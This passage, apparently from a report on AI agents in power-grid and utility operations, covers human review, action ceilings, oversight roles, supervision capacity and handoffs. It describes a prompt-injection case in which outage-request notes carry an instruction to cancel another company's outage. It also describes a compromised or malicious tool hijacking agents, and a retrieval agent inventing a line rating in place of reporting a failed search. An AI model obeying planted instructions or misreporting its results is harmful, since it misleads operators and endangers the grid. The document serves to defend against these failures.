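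*r* is the hardest value to determine from a company's own records, because nobody counts the errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the written policy states, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes. *r* is then close to zero, and review adds expense and delay but almost no protection.

### Losses that need a fixed ceiling

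The rule relies on averages, so it suits mistakes that a company can recover from, that occur independently of one another, and whose frequency the company has measured. For other mistakes, a fixed limit on what the agent may do without approval is safer, however low the estimated chance of harm. Companies set spending limits for employees in the same way, and keep them even for employees who have proved trustworthy.

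The rule treats even an irreversible loss, such as the death of a line worker, as a large cost that savings elsewhere can offset. It would therefore allow a small chance of killing a worker if review cost enough. OSHA's clearance procedure does not allow this trade-off. It requires the crew to test and earth the line every time, even if a thousand earlier tests found it de-energised.

Correlated losses cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the agent makes 200 schedule changes in one night, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, so the rule lets them all through unreviewed. If errors are independent, about one change will be harmful. But if all 200 rely on the same network model, a single wrong entry could make every change harmful at once, at a cost of $4 million. If the chance of that is also 0.5%, the expected loss is $20,000 in both cases, and the rule treats them the same.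 The second case is more dangerous for a grid because engineers typically plan for the loss of any one element, not for 200 simultaneous mistakes, and the combined damage may exceed the sum of the individual losses. A reviewer who consults the same faulty model will also miss the error. The ceiling should therefore apply to the agent's combined effect, for instance the amount of power it reroutes in an hour or the number of changes it makes before someone checks a sample.

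Poor estimates matter most for rare, severe losses. If an agent makes no harmful proposals in 300 representative trials, its rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 such trials without a failure. Trials from quiet months are also weak evidence of how the agent would behave during an ice storm. The estimate of *L* is no more reliable, because the loss from a blackout depends on the weather, its duration and what else fails.

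A ceiling will sometimes stop an agent from doing something useful in an emergency, and its exact level is partly arbitrary. People have to set it, as the guide on agentic AI advises, and the agent's permissions have to enforce it, because the agent may not follow an instruction in a prompt.

Ceilings can rise with experience. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interviewee discussing the energy industry wants humans in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. Many of the study's other interviewees expect a similar shift. But confidence is a risky measure because it also grows when nothing has tested the agent. A sounder condition for raising a ceiling would be a record of independent human checks on the agent's work in enough comparable cases, including difficult ones.

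### The planned outage, step by step

The table below applies the modes, the rule and the ceiling to the planned line outage. Companies with different costs could reasonably divide some of the decisions differently.

| Step | Possible harm from a mistake | What the rule or ceiling implies | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a new request | Later studies use a wrong entry | Review pays for data that the studies use, not for every remark | The agent flags discrepancies; staff validate the dates, equipment and connections |
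| Find the relevant procedures | Nobody opens one that applies | Reading the agent's list rarely reveals what is missing, so *r* is low | A fixed list names the compulsory procedures; the agent may add others |
| Study the effect on the grid | A false basis for approval | Simulations need no consent; review of assumptions and results pays | The agent runs the study; an engineer approves the assumptions and checks the results |
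| Choose the dates or a remedy | Extra cost, or a clash with other work | Months remain, so *d* is small and review usually pays | A planner compares options with the agent and chooses |
| File or amend the request | A missed deadline or a lost place in the queue | Review pays for the first filing and for changes of substance | The agent files with approval; it corrects minor entries under supervision |
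| Approve the outage | Overloads, or a blackout if something else fails | Above the ceiling: losses are large and correlated | PJM's staff decide; an agent may assemble the documents |
| Switch the line off or on | Injury, damage or loss of supply | Above the ceiling: some losses are irreversible | People give and carry out the commands |
| Issue and release the clearance | Death | Above the ceiling | The duty operator and the employee in charge |
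| Respond to an overload during the outage | Further lines trip | *d* decides | Relays act within seconds; if minutes remain, an agent may propose and a dispatcher decides |

Several rows split what a company might treat as one task. In the network study, the agent can run any number of simulations because they don't touch the real grid, but its results affect a later approval. Review therefore belongs at the beginning and end of the study. Picault and Goubet place review at similar points in their design for RTE.

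Approval has an inherent limit. When an agent searches for procedures, for example, a reviewer cannot tell from its list what it left out. Repeating the search would reveal any omission but would take up most of the time saved. A fixed list of compulsory documents takes less time and does not depend on anyone's vigilance.

The planner has to see all outage requests for the same equipment together. If an agent split a long job into several requests to gain later deadlines, each would look harmless by itself. Amendments should also be reviewed together, since a series of minor corrections can add up to a different outage.

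During an overload, an agent might correctly calculate that re-energising a line would solve the problem, even though a crew is still working on the line. The clearance procedure prevents re-energising in that case whether or not the agent knows about the crew, so the agent should have no permission to operate the switches, even with a dispatcher's approval. The dispatcher can use the agent's calculation and give the command through the ordinary procedure.

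### The case for deciding jointly

Mussi and colleagues, who come from universities, research institutes and companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic control, doubt that a good division of tasks is enough. They argue that people who merely supervise automation soon lose vigilance, tire, and forget skills they no longer use. A scheme that gives the agent every step that passes a cost test could leave a duty operator only responding to alarms and approving the agent's actions. Mussi and colleagues want AI designers to consider not only what people do well, but also whether the functions assigned to people form a sensible and meaningful role.

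Their alternative is to let people and AI work through a decision together. In one railway arrangement they describe, the AI can suggest ways to reschedule delayed trains or test a dispatcher's idea. The dispatcher can check the AI's suggestions against priorities and information that the system lacks. Both monitor the traffic and revise the plan as the traffic changes. For more autonomous systems, they propose that a person act as a "director" who instructs one or more agents, which then distribute the subtasks.

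*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. It presents a range of possible actions, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to draw on the duty operator's expertise and avoid both too much and too little reliance on the AI. For the planned outage, an agent could show that an April week is cheaper but clashes with maintenance at a power station, while a May week leaves less spare capacity. The planner might propose splitting the crew's work, and the agent would test that option too.

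The concern about passive supervision is well founded. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role, with meaningful tasks, at any level of automation, because they cannot keep track of a system's state passively. But an active role does not necessarily require joint decisions. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer located and identified a target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this division than under full automation. Dividing tasks can therefore keep people engaged if they retain a real decision, although releasing a weapon is very different from planning an outage over months.

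Joint work also weakens one of the main benefits of review, which is independent judgement. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that distinguishes between a person and a system that judge independently and a person whose judgement rests partly on what the system has shown them. A planner who has spent an afternoon developing an option with an agent has probably absorbed the agent's assumptions and is poorly placed to catch its errors. Working together may improve the proposal and so lower *p*, but *r* also falls if the same planner then approves it. The existing outage process addresses this by having the line's owner prepare the request and PJM's engineers study it separately, but the separation works only if the engineers do not rely on the same agent or the same faulty data.

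There is still little evidence for joint decisions. Mussi and colleagues present a perspective, not a trial, and acknowledge that real examples of people and AI learning from each other remain limited. They also note that there is little evidence on whether more transparent AI improves people's response times, workload or awareness. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite GridOptions as a deployed tool but give no figures on whether duty operators make better decisions with it.

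The disagreement is also narrower than it seems. Mussi and colleagues themselves call for a deliberate allocation of functions, with AI handling tasks that need speed and precision and people keeping decisions that need judgement. They accept full autonomy for certain tasks. Their argument is strongest when there are several defensible options and time to compare them, as in choosing dates and remedies for the planned outage. It is weak for the clearance, where the crew needs to know exactly who has authority over the line, and for relays, which leave no time for discussion.

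A planner who explores options with an agent will spend more time on each outage than one who approves a finished proposal, and needs enough practice in network studies to challenge the agent's results. A company that bought the agent to reduce planning hours may find that the best way to use it saves fewer hours than expected.

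## Job roles, reporting lines and staffing

After deciding which steps an agent may take, an infrastructure operator has to decide who sets the agent's limits, who watches it and who can switch it off. These duties fall partly to people already in the control room and partly to engineers, security staff and managers who rarely work there.

### Oversight in air traffic control

Air traffic control shows how people can share oversight across different timescales. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for describing human oversight and applies it to four fields. In its air traffic example, AI predicts flight paths, warns of possible collisions and recommends ways to avoid them.

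A front-line controller continuously watches one sector of airspace and accepts, changes or overrides each recommendation from the software. The controller must also pass aircraft safely to the next sector. A supervisor follows several sectors over a whole shift and monitors the software and the controllers' workload. The supervisor can split a sector that becomes too busy and merge sectors when traffic is light.

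Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight. They add a systemic layer, in which experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers look for patterns in logged errors, for instance weekly or monthly, and change the system. In a compliance layer, auditors and safety staff check that the organisation meets its legal and internal requirements. A controller who overrides one bad recommendation may not know that colleagues in other sectors have seen the same error. A monthly review would reveal the pattern, but it can't resolve an immediate conflict between two aircraft.

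Gaube and colleagues identify unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a risk, but their own example leaves unclear who may turn a system off. They give both people the authority to disable a malfunctioning system, then later suggest that supervisors decide when to activate or deactivate systems. A grid control room could avoid this confusion by allowing anyone on shift to stop an agent but only the supervisor to restart it. The rule is stricter for restarts because a hasty one can repeat the fault, whereas a needless stop usually just causes a delay.

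The air traffic example illustrates the template and is not a study of a particular control centre's performance. It covers only people who work with the AI or check it afterwards, so an infrastructure operator needs further roles for buying an agent, limiting what it can do and securing it.

### Eight roles

The table below adapts the air traffic roles to a grid company or water utility and adds the bodies that CISA and its partners name in their December 2025 guide. The reporting lines are mostly inferred, because the guide lists who should take part but not who reports to whom.

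| Role | What the person or body decides | What they must know | Reports to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty operator (changed) | Whether to accept, change or override an agent's proposal; when to take over | The equipment and the agent's typical failures | Shift supervisor | Gaube and colleagues, by analogy |
| Shift supervisor (changed) | Which agents run, who watches them, when a stopped agent restarts | Staff workload and problems across several areas | Operations manager | Gaube and colleagues, by analogy; restart rule inferred |
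| Agent owner (new) | The agent's purpose, which permissions to request, whether to keep using it | The job, the agent's record and its full cost | Head of the department that uses it | Inferred from ASD's ACSC on risk ownership |
| Engineer responsible for operating limits (changed) | The limits the agent must respect and the values that trigger fallback | The physics of the equipment and how its ratings vary | Chief engineer | Inferred from CISA on safe operating bounds |
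| Security team (changed) | Access controls; when to cut off a compromised agent | Attacks on AI and on OT | Chief information security officer | Tasks from CISA; power to cut off inferred |
| Safety function (changed) | Whether the process is still safe with the agent; when to suspend it | Hazards, safety rules and the agent's failure modes | A director outside operations | CISA; powers adapted from Gaube and colleagues |
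| Governance board (new, or an added duty) | Which jobs agents may do, the ceilings on their actions, disputes between the other roles | Enough about operations, AI and risk to question the experts | Chief executive | CISA names such boards; powers inferred |
| Supplier (changed) | How to build and correct the product within the contract | The model, its known faults and the customer's operating conditions | Agent owner, through the contract | CISA; contact point inferred |

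The agent owner is the named manager accountable for an agent's purpose, permissions and performance. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations define "risk ownership" in their policies and use only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts. Giving that duty to one manager is a practical inference from this guidance. For an agent that handles outage requests, the head of outage planning is the obvious candidate because they know what a good request looks like.

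The agent owner should request permissions but not grant them, because a manager with a target for faster processing has a reason to remove any check that slows the agent down. The security team can grant access after the engineer responsible for operating limits has set the numerical bounds. That engineer would know, for example, that a power line can safely carry less current on a hot, still day, so one fixed limit may be wrong for part of the year.

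The safety function needs to be independent of operations because it may have to suspend an agent that a busy department relies on. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, compliance staff can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend systems, and they are clearly separate from operational roles. CISA and its partners want the people who maintain safety and incident procedures to add the new ways an AI system can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it.

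Several companies may share responsibility for one agent. CISA and its partners compare the arrangement to cloud computing, where customer and provider divide the duties, and ask infrastructure operators to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator or managed service provider. They also want the contract to state what AI features the product contains, and vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The agent owner should settle beforehand which company the duty operator calls when the agent is faulty, including at night.

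A small water utility will not have eight separate people or bodies for these roles. Gaube and colleagues point out that one person can fill more than one role, and an experienced engineer could reasonably own an agent and set its limits. Giving the agent's owner the safety role as well is riskier, because the person who wants the agent to succeed would also decide whether to suspend it.

According to Gaube and colleagues, people who oversee AI need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and they need to understand the situation. Otherwise, the role gives them responsibility, and perhaps the blame, for harm they lack the means to prevent. A shift supervisor is in this position if they can switch an agent off only by calling the supplier.

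### Local and central ownership

A company can let each operations team own its agents or give them all to a central AI group. The duties involved suggest how each structure is likely to fail, but this is reasoning rather than evidence from companies that have tried them.

Suppose PJM changes a deadline for outage requests. If the planning team owns its agent, a planner can notice the old deadline in a draft and have the agent corrected that afternoon. But a neighbouring region's team may run its own agent and may not hear about the correction. If a central team owns the agent, one change reaches both regions, but the planner has to report the problem to people who don't do outage planning and may have many other requests to handle.

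Local ownership also makes it easy to lose track of agents. A team may build one for a busy season, stop using it and leave its permissions in place. Two teams' agents can work against each other, for instance if one schedules maintenance on a line that the other relies on as the backup for a different outage. Each agent might perform well by its own team's measures while neither team checks the combined effect.

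Central ownership can lead to a different kind of neglect, because planners may regard the agent as the AI group's responsibility and stop reporting small errors. The AI group can see that the software is running and responding quickly, but may not recognise a poor outage plan. A faulty update can also reach every department on the same day, so one mistake could cause harm in many places at once, as with the shared network model in the 200 schedule changes.

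ASD's ACSC and its partners favour some central control. They recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, denying access to any agent not in it, and checking each request against policy at a central point. In their example of the risk, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can now change contracts and approve payments.

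A registry cannot show whether an agent is good at outage planning, though. A sensible compromise is for the central group to run the registry, common software and testing, while each operations team provides an agent owner who is responsible for the agent's purpose and results. Under this split, it may be unclear which side is responsible for a fault. If the agent files a request with the wrong date, the planning team may blame the software and the central group may blame the instructions. The agent owner should have the authority to suspend the agent until they find the cause.

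### Separation of duties among agents

Companies often divide a sensitive transaction among employees so that no one can complete it alone. One person orders goods, another approves the payment, and a third checks the accounts. The planned line outage has a similar division among the line's owner, PJM and the crew.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend separation of duties among agents too, with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The guide gives only the names and asks for clear boundaries between them. For outage requests, the permissions might look like this:

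1. The Orchestrator breaks the job into steps and assigns them. It cannot open outside documents or submit anything.
2. The Reader searches past outages, procedures and the notes in each request. It can read these sources but cannot change them.
3. The Actuator files or amends requests. It accepts only a few fixed fields, such as the equipment and dates, and files a new request only after a planner has approved it.

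Separating the agents helps when a document contains a harmful instruction. Suppose someone plants an instruction in the notes on a request to cancel another company's outage. A single agent that reads notes and submits changes might obey it. With separate agents, the Reader has no permission to cancel anything, and the Actuator never sees the notes. The instruction could still reach the Actuator if the Reader's summary misled the Orchestrator, so the Actuator's own limits and the planner's approval are still necessary.

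Other staff rules carry over to agents. A deputy's authority normally ends when the manager returns, and ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise want delegations between agents to expire. They would forbid agents to change their own privileges. They would also keep agents from writing to the logs, much as companies keep the people who make payments from editing audit records.

The resemblance is limited, however, because separating duties among staff works partly by involving a second person who has different knowledge and a personal reason to refuse a dubious request. Agents built on the same language model may share the same misunderstanding. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human should also approve those with high stakes. If the agents are copies of one model working from the same data, their joint approval is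 only slightly better than approval by one agent.

Separation can also make errors harder to trace. In another example from ASD's ACSC, planning, retrieval and execution agents together produce a wrong payment or record, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused it. The company should therefore appoint one agent owner for the whole chain. Otherwise each component's owner could show that their own part was done correctly, and nobody would be accountable for the result.

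### How many agents one person can supervise

A company also needs to know how many agents a duty operator can watch. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it as a way to measure how much attention robots demand. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to peak performance. The formula is

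fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one duty operator can supervise six agents (a fan-out of 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6). While the first agent works alone, the operator can attend to the other five for 4 minutes each before returning to it.

Six agents is an upper bound and too many to plan a shift around, because at 4 minutes each they fill the whole 24-minute cycle and leave no time for telephone calls, alarms or rest. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the duty operator could supervise four agents, which would take up 67% of the cycle.

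The formula assumes identical, independent robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the rest. If one agent can work alone for only 10 minutes, a duty operator has time to attend to only two others before returning to it, and so can supervise three agents in strict rotation. Visiting that agent twice as often as the others would raise the total to five, but would again leave the operator no free time.

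Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a vehicle waits before a person attends to it. It may wait because the person is busy with another, or because the person has not noticed the problem. The formula becomes

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With an average wait of 4 minutes, the example gives 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5, or three agents in practice. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation in which each person supervised four military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because people had lost track of the situation. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated version where people handled only exceptions. Reductions of that size would cut a capacity of six agents to about two or just under four. The percentages do not transfer directly from a bombing mission to outage planning, but an agent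 that needs help can go unnoticed in any control room.

#### When all agents need attention at once

The formula's assumption of independence fails in a storm. Suppose six agents each watch one district of the grid, and the storm overloads a line in every district at once. As in the earlier overload, the proposals arrive at minute 2 and the Last Time To Decide is minute 11. A duty operator who needs 4 minutes per proposal finishes the first at minute 6 and the second at minute 10. The third would take until minute 14, so four of the six districts get no decision in time.

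Three duty operators could decide all six cases in time, although one person is enough under the basic formula. Even three might struggle, because rerouting power in one district can overload the next, so the operators would have to consult each other. The storm would probably change neglect time and interaction time as well. Crandall and colleagues expect a robot to need attention sooner in a more complex environment. If the storm cuts neglect time to 4 minutes and raises interaction time to 8, the fan-out is 1.5, so one person can supervise only one agent.

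The number of agents on urgent work should therefore depend on the worst hour the company plans for. Staffing for that hour is expensive, because one extra seat in a control room that never closes must be filled 168 hours a week. That takes more than four full-time jobs of 40 hours, before holidays, sickness and training. The company could instead keep trained people on call. The shift supervisor could also suspend agents whose work can wait, such as those that check next month's outage requests, and divide those on urgent work among staff, as an air traffic supervisor splits a busy sector.

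Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several people supervising independent robots and found a correlation between specialisation and performance. Their simulation also suggested that people may be more effective below full capacity. These findings modestly support giving each duty operator a fixed set of districts and keeping their workload below full capacity.

#### Estimating the review work

Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 4 minutes per review, that is about 26 hours of staff time per 1,000 jobs for one and 20 for the other. An infrastructure operator should measure the review load in its own trials before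 deciding how many reviewers to assign.

Long neglect times are still uncommon. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps may take an agent only a few minutes, so a company should test an agent before counting on it to work unattended for 20 minutes.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "oversight saturation" as the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review, and notes that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. Longer waits for proposals to be reviewed would be one warning sign, but they may not appear if reviewers clear the queue by approving everything. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that automated supervisors could help when human attention runs out. Someone would still have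 to supervise that software, which would add to the work of the agent owner and the safety function.

### Staff shortages and how workers respond

Many companies hope that AI will help with a shortage of skilled staff. *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Hauptman, 2025) offers a framework of three questions for deciding when it can. Hauptman is a researcher at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

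1. *Is the gap one of capacity or capability?* In a capacity gap, the organisation can no longer find enough people for work it has always done. In a capability gap, it faces new work that its staff are not equipped to do.
2. *What would the AI's role be?* The organisation defines the tasks and the degree of autonomy, much as it would write a job description. Hauptman considers AI suited to analysing large amounts of data and applying predefined actions strictly, and people better at nuanced judgement, new situations and precise physical work.
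3. *How should the AI fit into the team?* It should communicate through the channels the team already uses, explain itself without flooding people with detail and respect the team's ethical code.

Hauptman thinks AI rarely solves a capacity gap. If people leave because of pay or rigid hours, she thinks the company should improve the jobs. Replacing people in work that suits them can make the remaining staff fear for their jobs and leave sooner. She considers AI more promising where long training or low status puts young people off and a single employer can do little about it. She says AI is almost always valuable for a capability gap.

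A utility may struggle to replace experienced outage planners who are retiring. If nobody applies because a neighbouring company pays more, an AI agent would not fix the cause of the shortage. If applicants are scarce because the work takes years to learn, an agent that checks routine requests could free the remaining planners for network studies. But new planners may learn the grid by checking these requests. If so, the utility would need another way to train them to avoid a worse shortage in ten years.

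Hauptman calls the framework a conversation starter and presents no case studies. She is more confident about capability gaps than the evidence she cites justifies. Most research on human-AI teams took place in games or other low-risk settings, and in some experiments mixed teams were more likely to underperform than all-human or all-AI teams. The first question is still useful because it makes a company consider why it is short of staff before it buys an agent.

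Hauptman cites more than 500,000 unfilled cybersecurity-related jobs in the United States in 2024 and an energy sector seeking over 200,000 employees within three years, but neither figure measures the shortage of duty operators. Some of her sources on staff turnover and an ageing workforce in the power industry date from 2006, so they are weak evidence about control rooms today.

Agents can add to a staff shortage as well as relieve it. To run them, utilities need security staff who understand both AI and operational technology, and engineers who can set operating limits. A utility that saves planning hours but cannot hire a security specialist to look after the agent still has a shortage, now in a job that may be harder to fill.

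CISA and its partners recommend training existing OT teams in the basics of AI and how attackers might exploit it, and giving them clear written procedures. They also want staff to practise checking an AI system's output by other means. For example, if an agent reports that a pump is healthy, a duty operator could compare a separate vibration reading or send someone to listen to the pump. This practice also helps staff keep the manual skills they will need if the agent fails.

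Workers' responses depend on what the AI takes over. In interviews that Hauptman cites, people who respond to cyber incidents wanted AI to help them by collecting and analysing network data faster than a human analyst could. Participants in another study worried that separate, delayed updates from an AI would add to their mental load. Hauptman's evidence covers individual workers but not unions, which may have a say when an agent changes shift patterns, staffing levels or job descriptions. A company can make its plans clearer to workers and unions by stating which tasks the agent will take, which posts it will affect and who will have time to supervise it. The law may also require a licence for some jobs, which limits how far the company can redesign them.

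## Handoffs between people, shifts, agents and organisations

A job shared by duty operators, agents and several companies often changes hands before it is finished. A handoff is the transfer of a task, with its information and authority, from one person, agent or organisation to another. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists unsafe handoffs as one of the ways people lose effective control of AI in infrastructure.

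### What a complete handoff carries

Suppose an agent has spent a week arranging the nine-day line outage, and a planner now has to take over. The planner needs six things.

| Element | What it covers | In the outage example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The goal and the reason for it | Repair a circuit breaker before the summer peak |
| Present state | What is true now, and when someone last checked | Request filed for 12 April; study based on Monday's network model |
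| Open work | Unfinished steps and replies still due | The power station has not answered the warning |
| Limits | What the receiver must not do or exceed | The crew is unavailable after 30 April |
| Authority | What the receiver may decide, and until when | May change the dates until Friday; a new request needs approval |
| Confirmation | The receiver restates the essentials and accepts the job | The planner repeats the dates and mentions the missing reply |

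A handoff can transfer information and authority at different times. If the planner receives the file but the agent keeps its right to amend the request, both may change the dates. If the agent loses that right before the planner accepts the job, nobody is responsible for following up with the power station. The authority should therefore move at a stated moment, and an agent's share of it should expire unless someone renews it.

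Confirmation is easy to leave out because a handoff looks complete without it. A message marked as read shows only that someone opened it. If the receiver restates the essentials, the sender can notice a misunderstanding, such as the receiver having the wrong week in mind.

### From person to agent and back

A handoff to an agent can fail before the agent starts work if the person leaves out something they know. For example, a planner may know from a telephone call that the power station could move its own maintenance, but may never have written this down. A new colleague might ask, whereas an agent may make a plausible assumption. The agent should therefore restate the goal, dates and limits before it starts. In the RTE design, the engineer's approval of the plan partly serves this purpose.

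Taking a job back is harder because the person may have been doing something else. Many measurements of this difficulty come from research on cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. In these experiments, the driver may read or write emails until the car issues a takeover request, which comes a set time before an obstacle or the end of the road.

Takeover time is the time from the request to take over until manual driving starts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when another task demanded their attention. Older drivers typically took longer than younger ones under the same conditions.

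These figures measure how soon people act, which can be before they understand the situation. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites evidence that drivers who have already taken control still need time to perceive all the relevant objects around them. It also explains that early recommendations of 3 to 5 seconds' warning came from expert drivers who were doing nothing but waiting to take over. A duty operator who is on the telephone when an agent hands over a task is less ready than those drivers were.

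Other experiments varied the length of the warning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports one in which drivers detected 29% of hazards when they had 3 seconds to take over and 49% when they had 6. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with a 3-second warning but most safely with a 7-second one. Tan and Zhang found that drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds. A company that judged its handoffs by reaction time alone could choose too short a warning.

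Some real cars give drivers far less time to take over than any of these experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles in situations that their steering automation could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver with an average takeover time would have taken control about two seconds too late.

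The worst case is a silent failure, in which the automation stops working properly without a takeover request. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* describes one experiment in which even drivers who were watching the road strayed from their lane. In another, a warning to look out for hazards was not enough when given instead of an explicit request to take over. But an early warning to start monitoring improved drivers' awareness, as did spoken guidance about where to look. This suggests handing over in two stages, first with a notice that help may be needed and then with a clear transfer.

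Control room operators, like drivers, can probably act before they understand the situation, but the times in seconds for drivers do not apply to them. A driver looks at one stretch of road, while a duty operator may have to work out the state of a whole district from several screens, though often with minutes to do it. In the earlier overload example, the Last Time To Decide is minute 11 and a proper check takes 4 minutes. If the agent hands over at minute 8, the duty operator can easily issue a command in time but cannot finish the check. The agent therefore has to hand over by minute 7, and earlier if the operator is likely to be busy.

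A company can use a training simulator to measure how long its operators need to take over from an agent. The instructor would let an agent fail partway through a task, stop the exercise at intervals, and ask the duty operator which line is overloaded, what the agent has already tried and what is still pending. The time until most operators answer correctly is a better basis for planning than the time until they press a button.

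### From one shift to the next

An agent can keep working through a shift change, so its unfinished task may pass to someone who doesn't know it exists. Infrastructure companies have had the same problem with work left unfinished by people. The best-known case is Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, where explosions and fire killed most of the people on board in 1988.

During the day, workers had removed a safety valve from the pipework of one of two pumps and put a temporary cover over the opening. They did not finish the job before the evening. The valve work and the pump's maintenance had separate permits, and the night shift did not learn that the valve was missing. When the other pump failed, the night shift tried to start the pump with the missing valve. Gas condensate escaped at the cover and ignited. Lord Cullen's public inquiry blamed failures in both the shift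 handover and the permit system.

The information was in a document about a different job. An agent that prepares a pump for restart could make the same mistake if it looks only at permits for that pump. If it searches for all open work on connected equipment, it could find a separate permit in seconds, provided someone has entered the permit in the system. For the same reason, a shift handover should list open work by equipment as well as by job.

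There is evidence from hospitals that better handoffs reduce harm. In the I-PASS study, Starmer and colleagues introduced a structured handoff for junior doctors at several children's hospitals, and medical errors and preventable harm to patients both fell. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates what they have heard.

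The study compared the same hospitals before and after the programme, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The programme also included training and feedback, so a utility that copied only the checklist might not get the same benefit. Still, the five parts fit an agent's unfinished work fairly well. "Illness severity" would become the urgency of each open job, and the contingency plan would cover what the next shift should do if, say, the power station refuses the proposed dates.

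A named person on the incoming shift has to take over each running task. The natural choice is whoever takes over the desk where the task started, since they also take over that desk's telephone calls and alarms. The agent owner is not a substitute, because they may be asleep when the agent needs an answer. If nobody accepts a task, the shift supervisor should stop it or assign it before the outgoing staff leave.

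Approvals for actions not yet taken should lapse at the shift change unless the incoming person renews them. Suppose a planner approves an amendment at 17:50 for the agent to file at 06:00 the next morning, and another line fails at 21:00. The approval is still on record, but the planner gave it on the assumption that this line was in service. Renewal takes little effort when an outage is months away. During an emergency, the outgoing operator should instead stay until the action is complete or the replacement understands it.

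The log has to let the incoming person reconstruct the job without asking the agent. For each open task it should show:

- who gave the agent the task, in what words, and who is now responsible for it
- what the agent has done, with times and results, including attempts that failed
- what it will do next, and any action it has already scheduled
- which approvals it holds, who gave them and when they lapse
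- which data it used, and how old those data are
- which replies it is waiting for

A complete record may be too long to use at a shift change. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' logs can become very large and that much of their content may be repetitive, loosely structured or of little use for oversight. Fixed rules can extract a short list of open items from the log, such as every message without a reply and every approval without a completed action. The agent's own summary can supplement that list but should not replace it.

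### From one agent to another

Agents can pass work to each other many times within a single job, often with nobody reading the messages. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe how this could go wrong in a system of planning, retrieval and execution agents that choose tools and delegate tasks with too few checks. Applied to outage planning, their scenario would run roughly like this:

1. Because of a small flaw in how the system coordinates its agents, the planning agent hands over an ambiguous subtask, such as "check the line for April". It does not specify which section of line or which week.
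2. The retrieval agent cannot complete the subtask and sends it back. The planning agent makes a new plan and hands it over again, in equally vague terms.
3. The repeated attempts multiply messages and tool calls until the system runs short of computing resources, and some searches fail.
4. Instead of reporting a failed search, the retrieval agent supplies a plausible but invented line rating.
5. The execution agent accepts the rating as fact and runs the network study with it.
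6. Under these conditions an agent picks a faulty or malicious outside tool. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system, and these spread because the agents trust one another.

The guide's example is hypothetical, but its first five steps require no attacker. A study based on an invented rating could look normal, and only someone who compared the rating with the equipment records would notice the error.

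Small error rates add up over a long chain of handoffs. If a job passes through five handoffs, each with a 2% chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects, about one job in ten will end with an error (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%). If every receiver caught and corrected half of these errors, about one job in twenty would. Both calculations assume that the handoffs fail independently, which is doubtful if the agents share a model.

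To catch errors early, the receiver must be able to refuse work. An agent that gets a subtask that lacks a line section or a date should return it and name the missing fields. After a second failure, the job should go to a person. A failed search should return a fixed error code that the next program recognises, because a language model may later turn a sentence such as "no rating was available" into a number.

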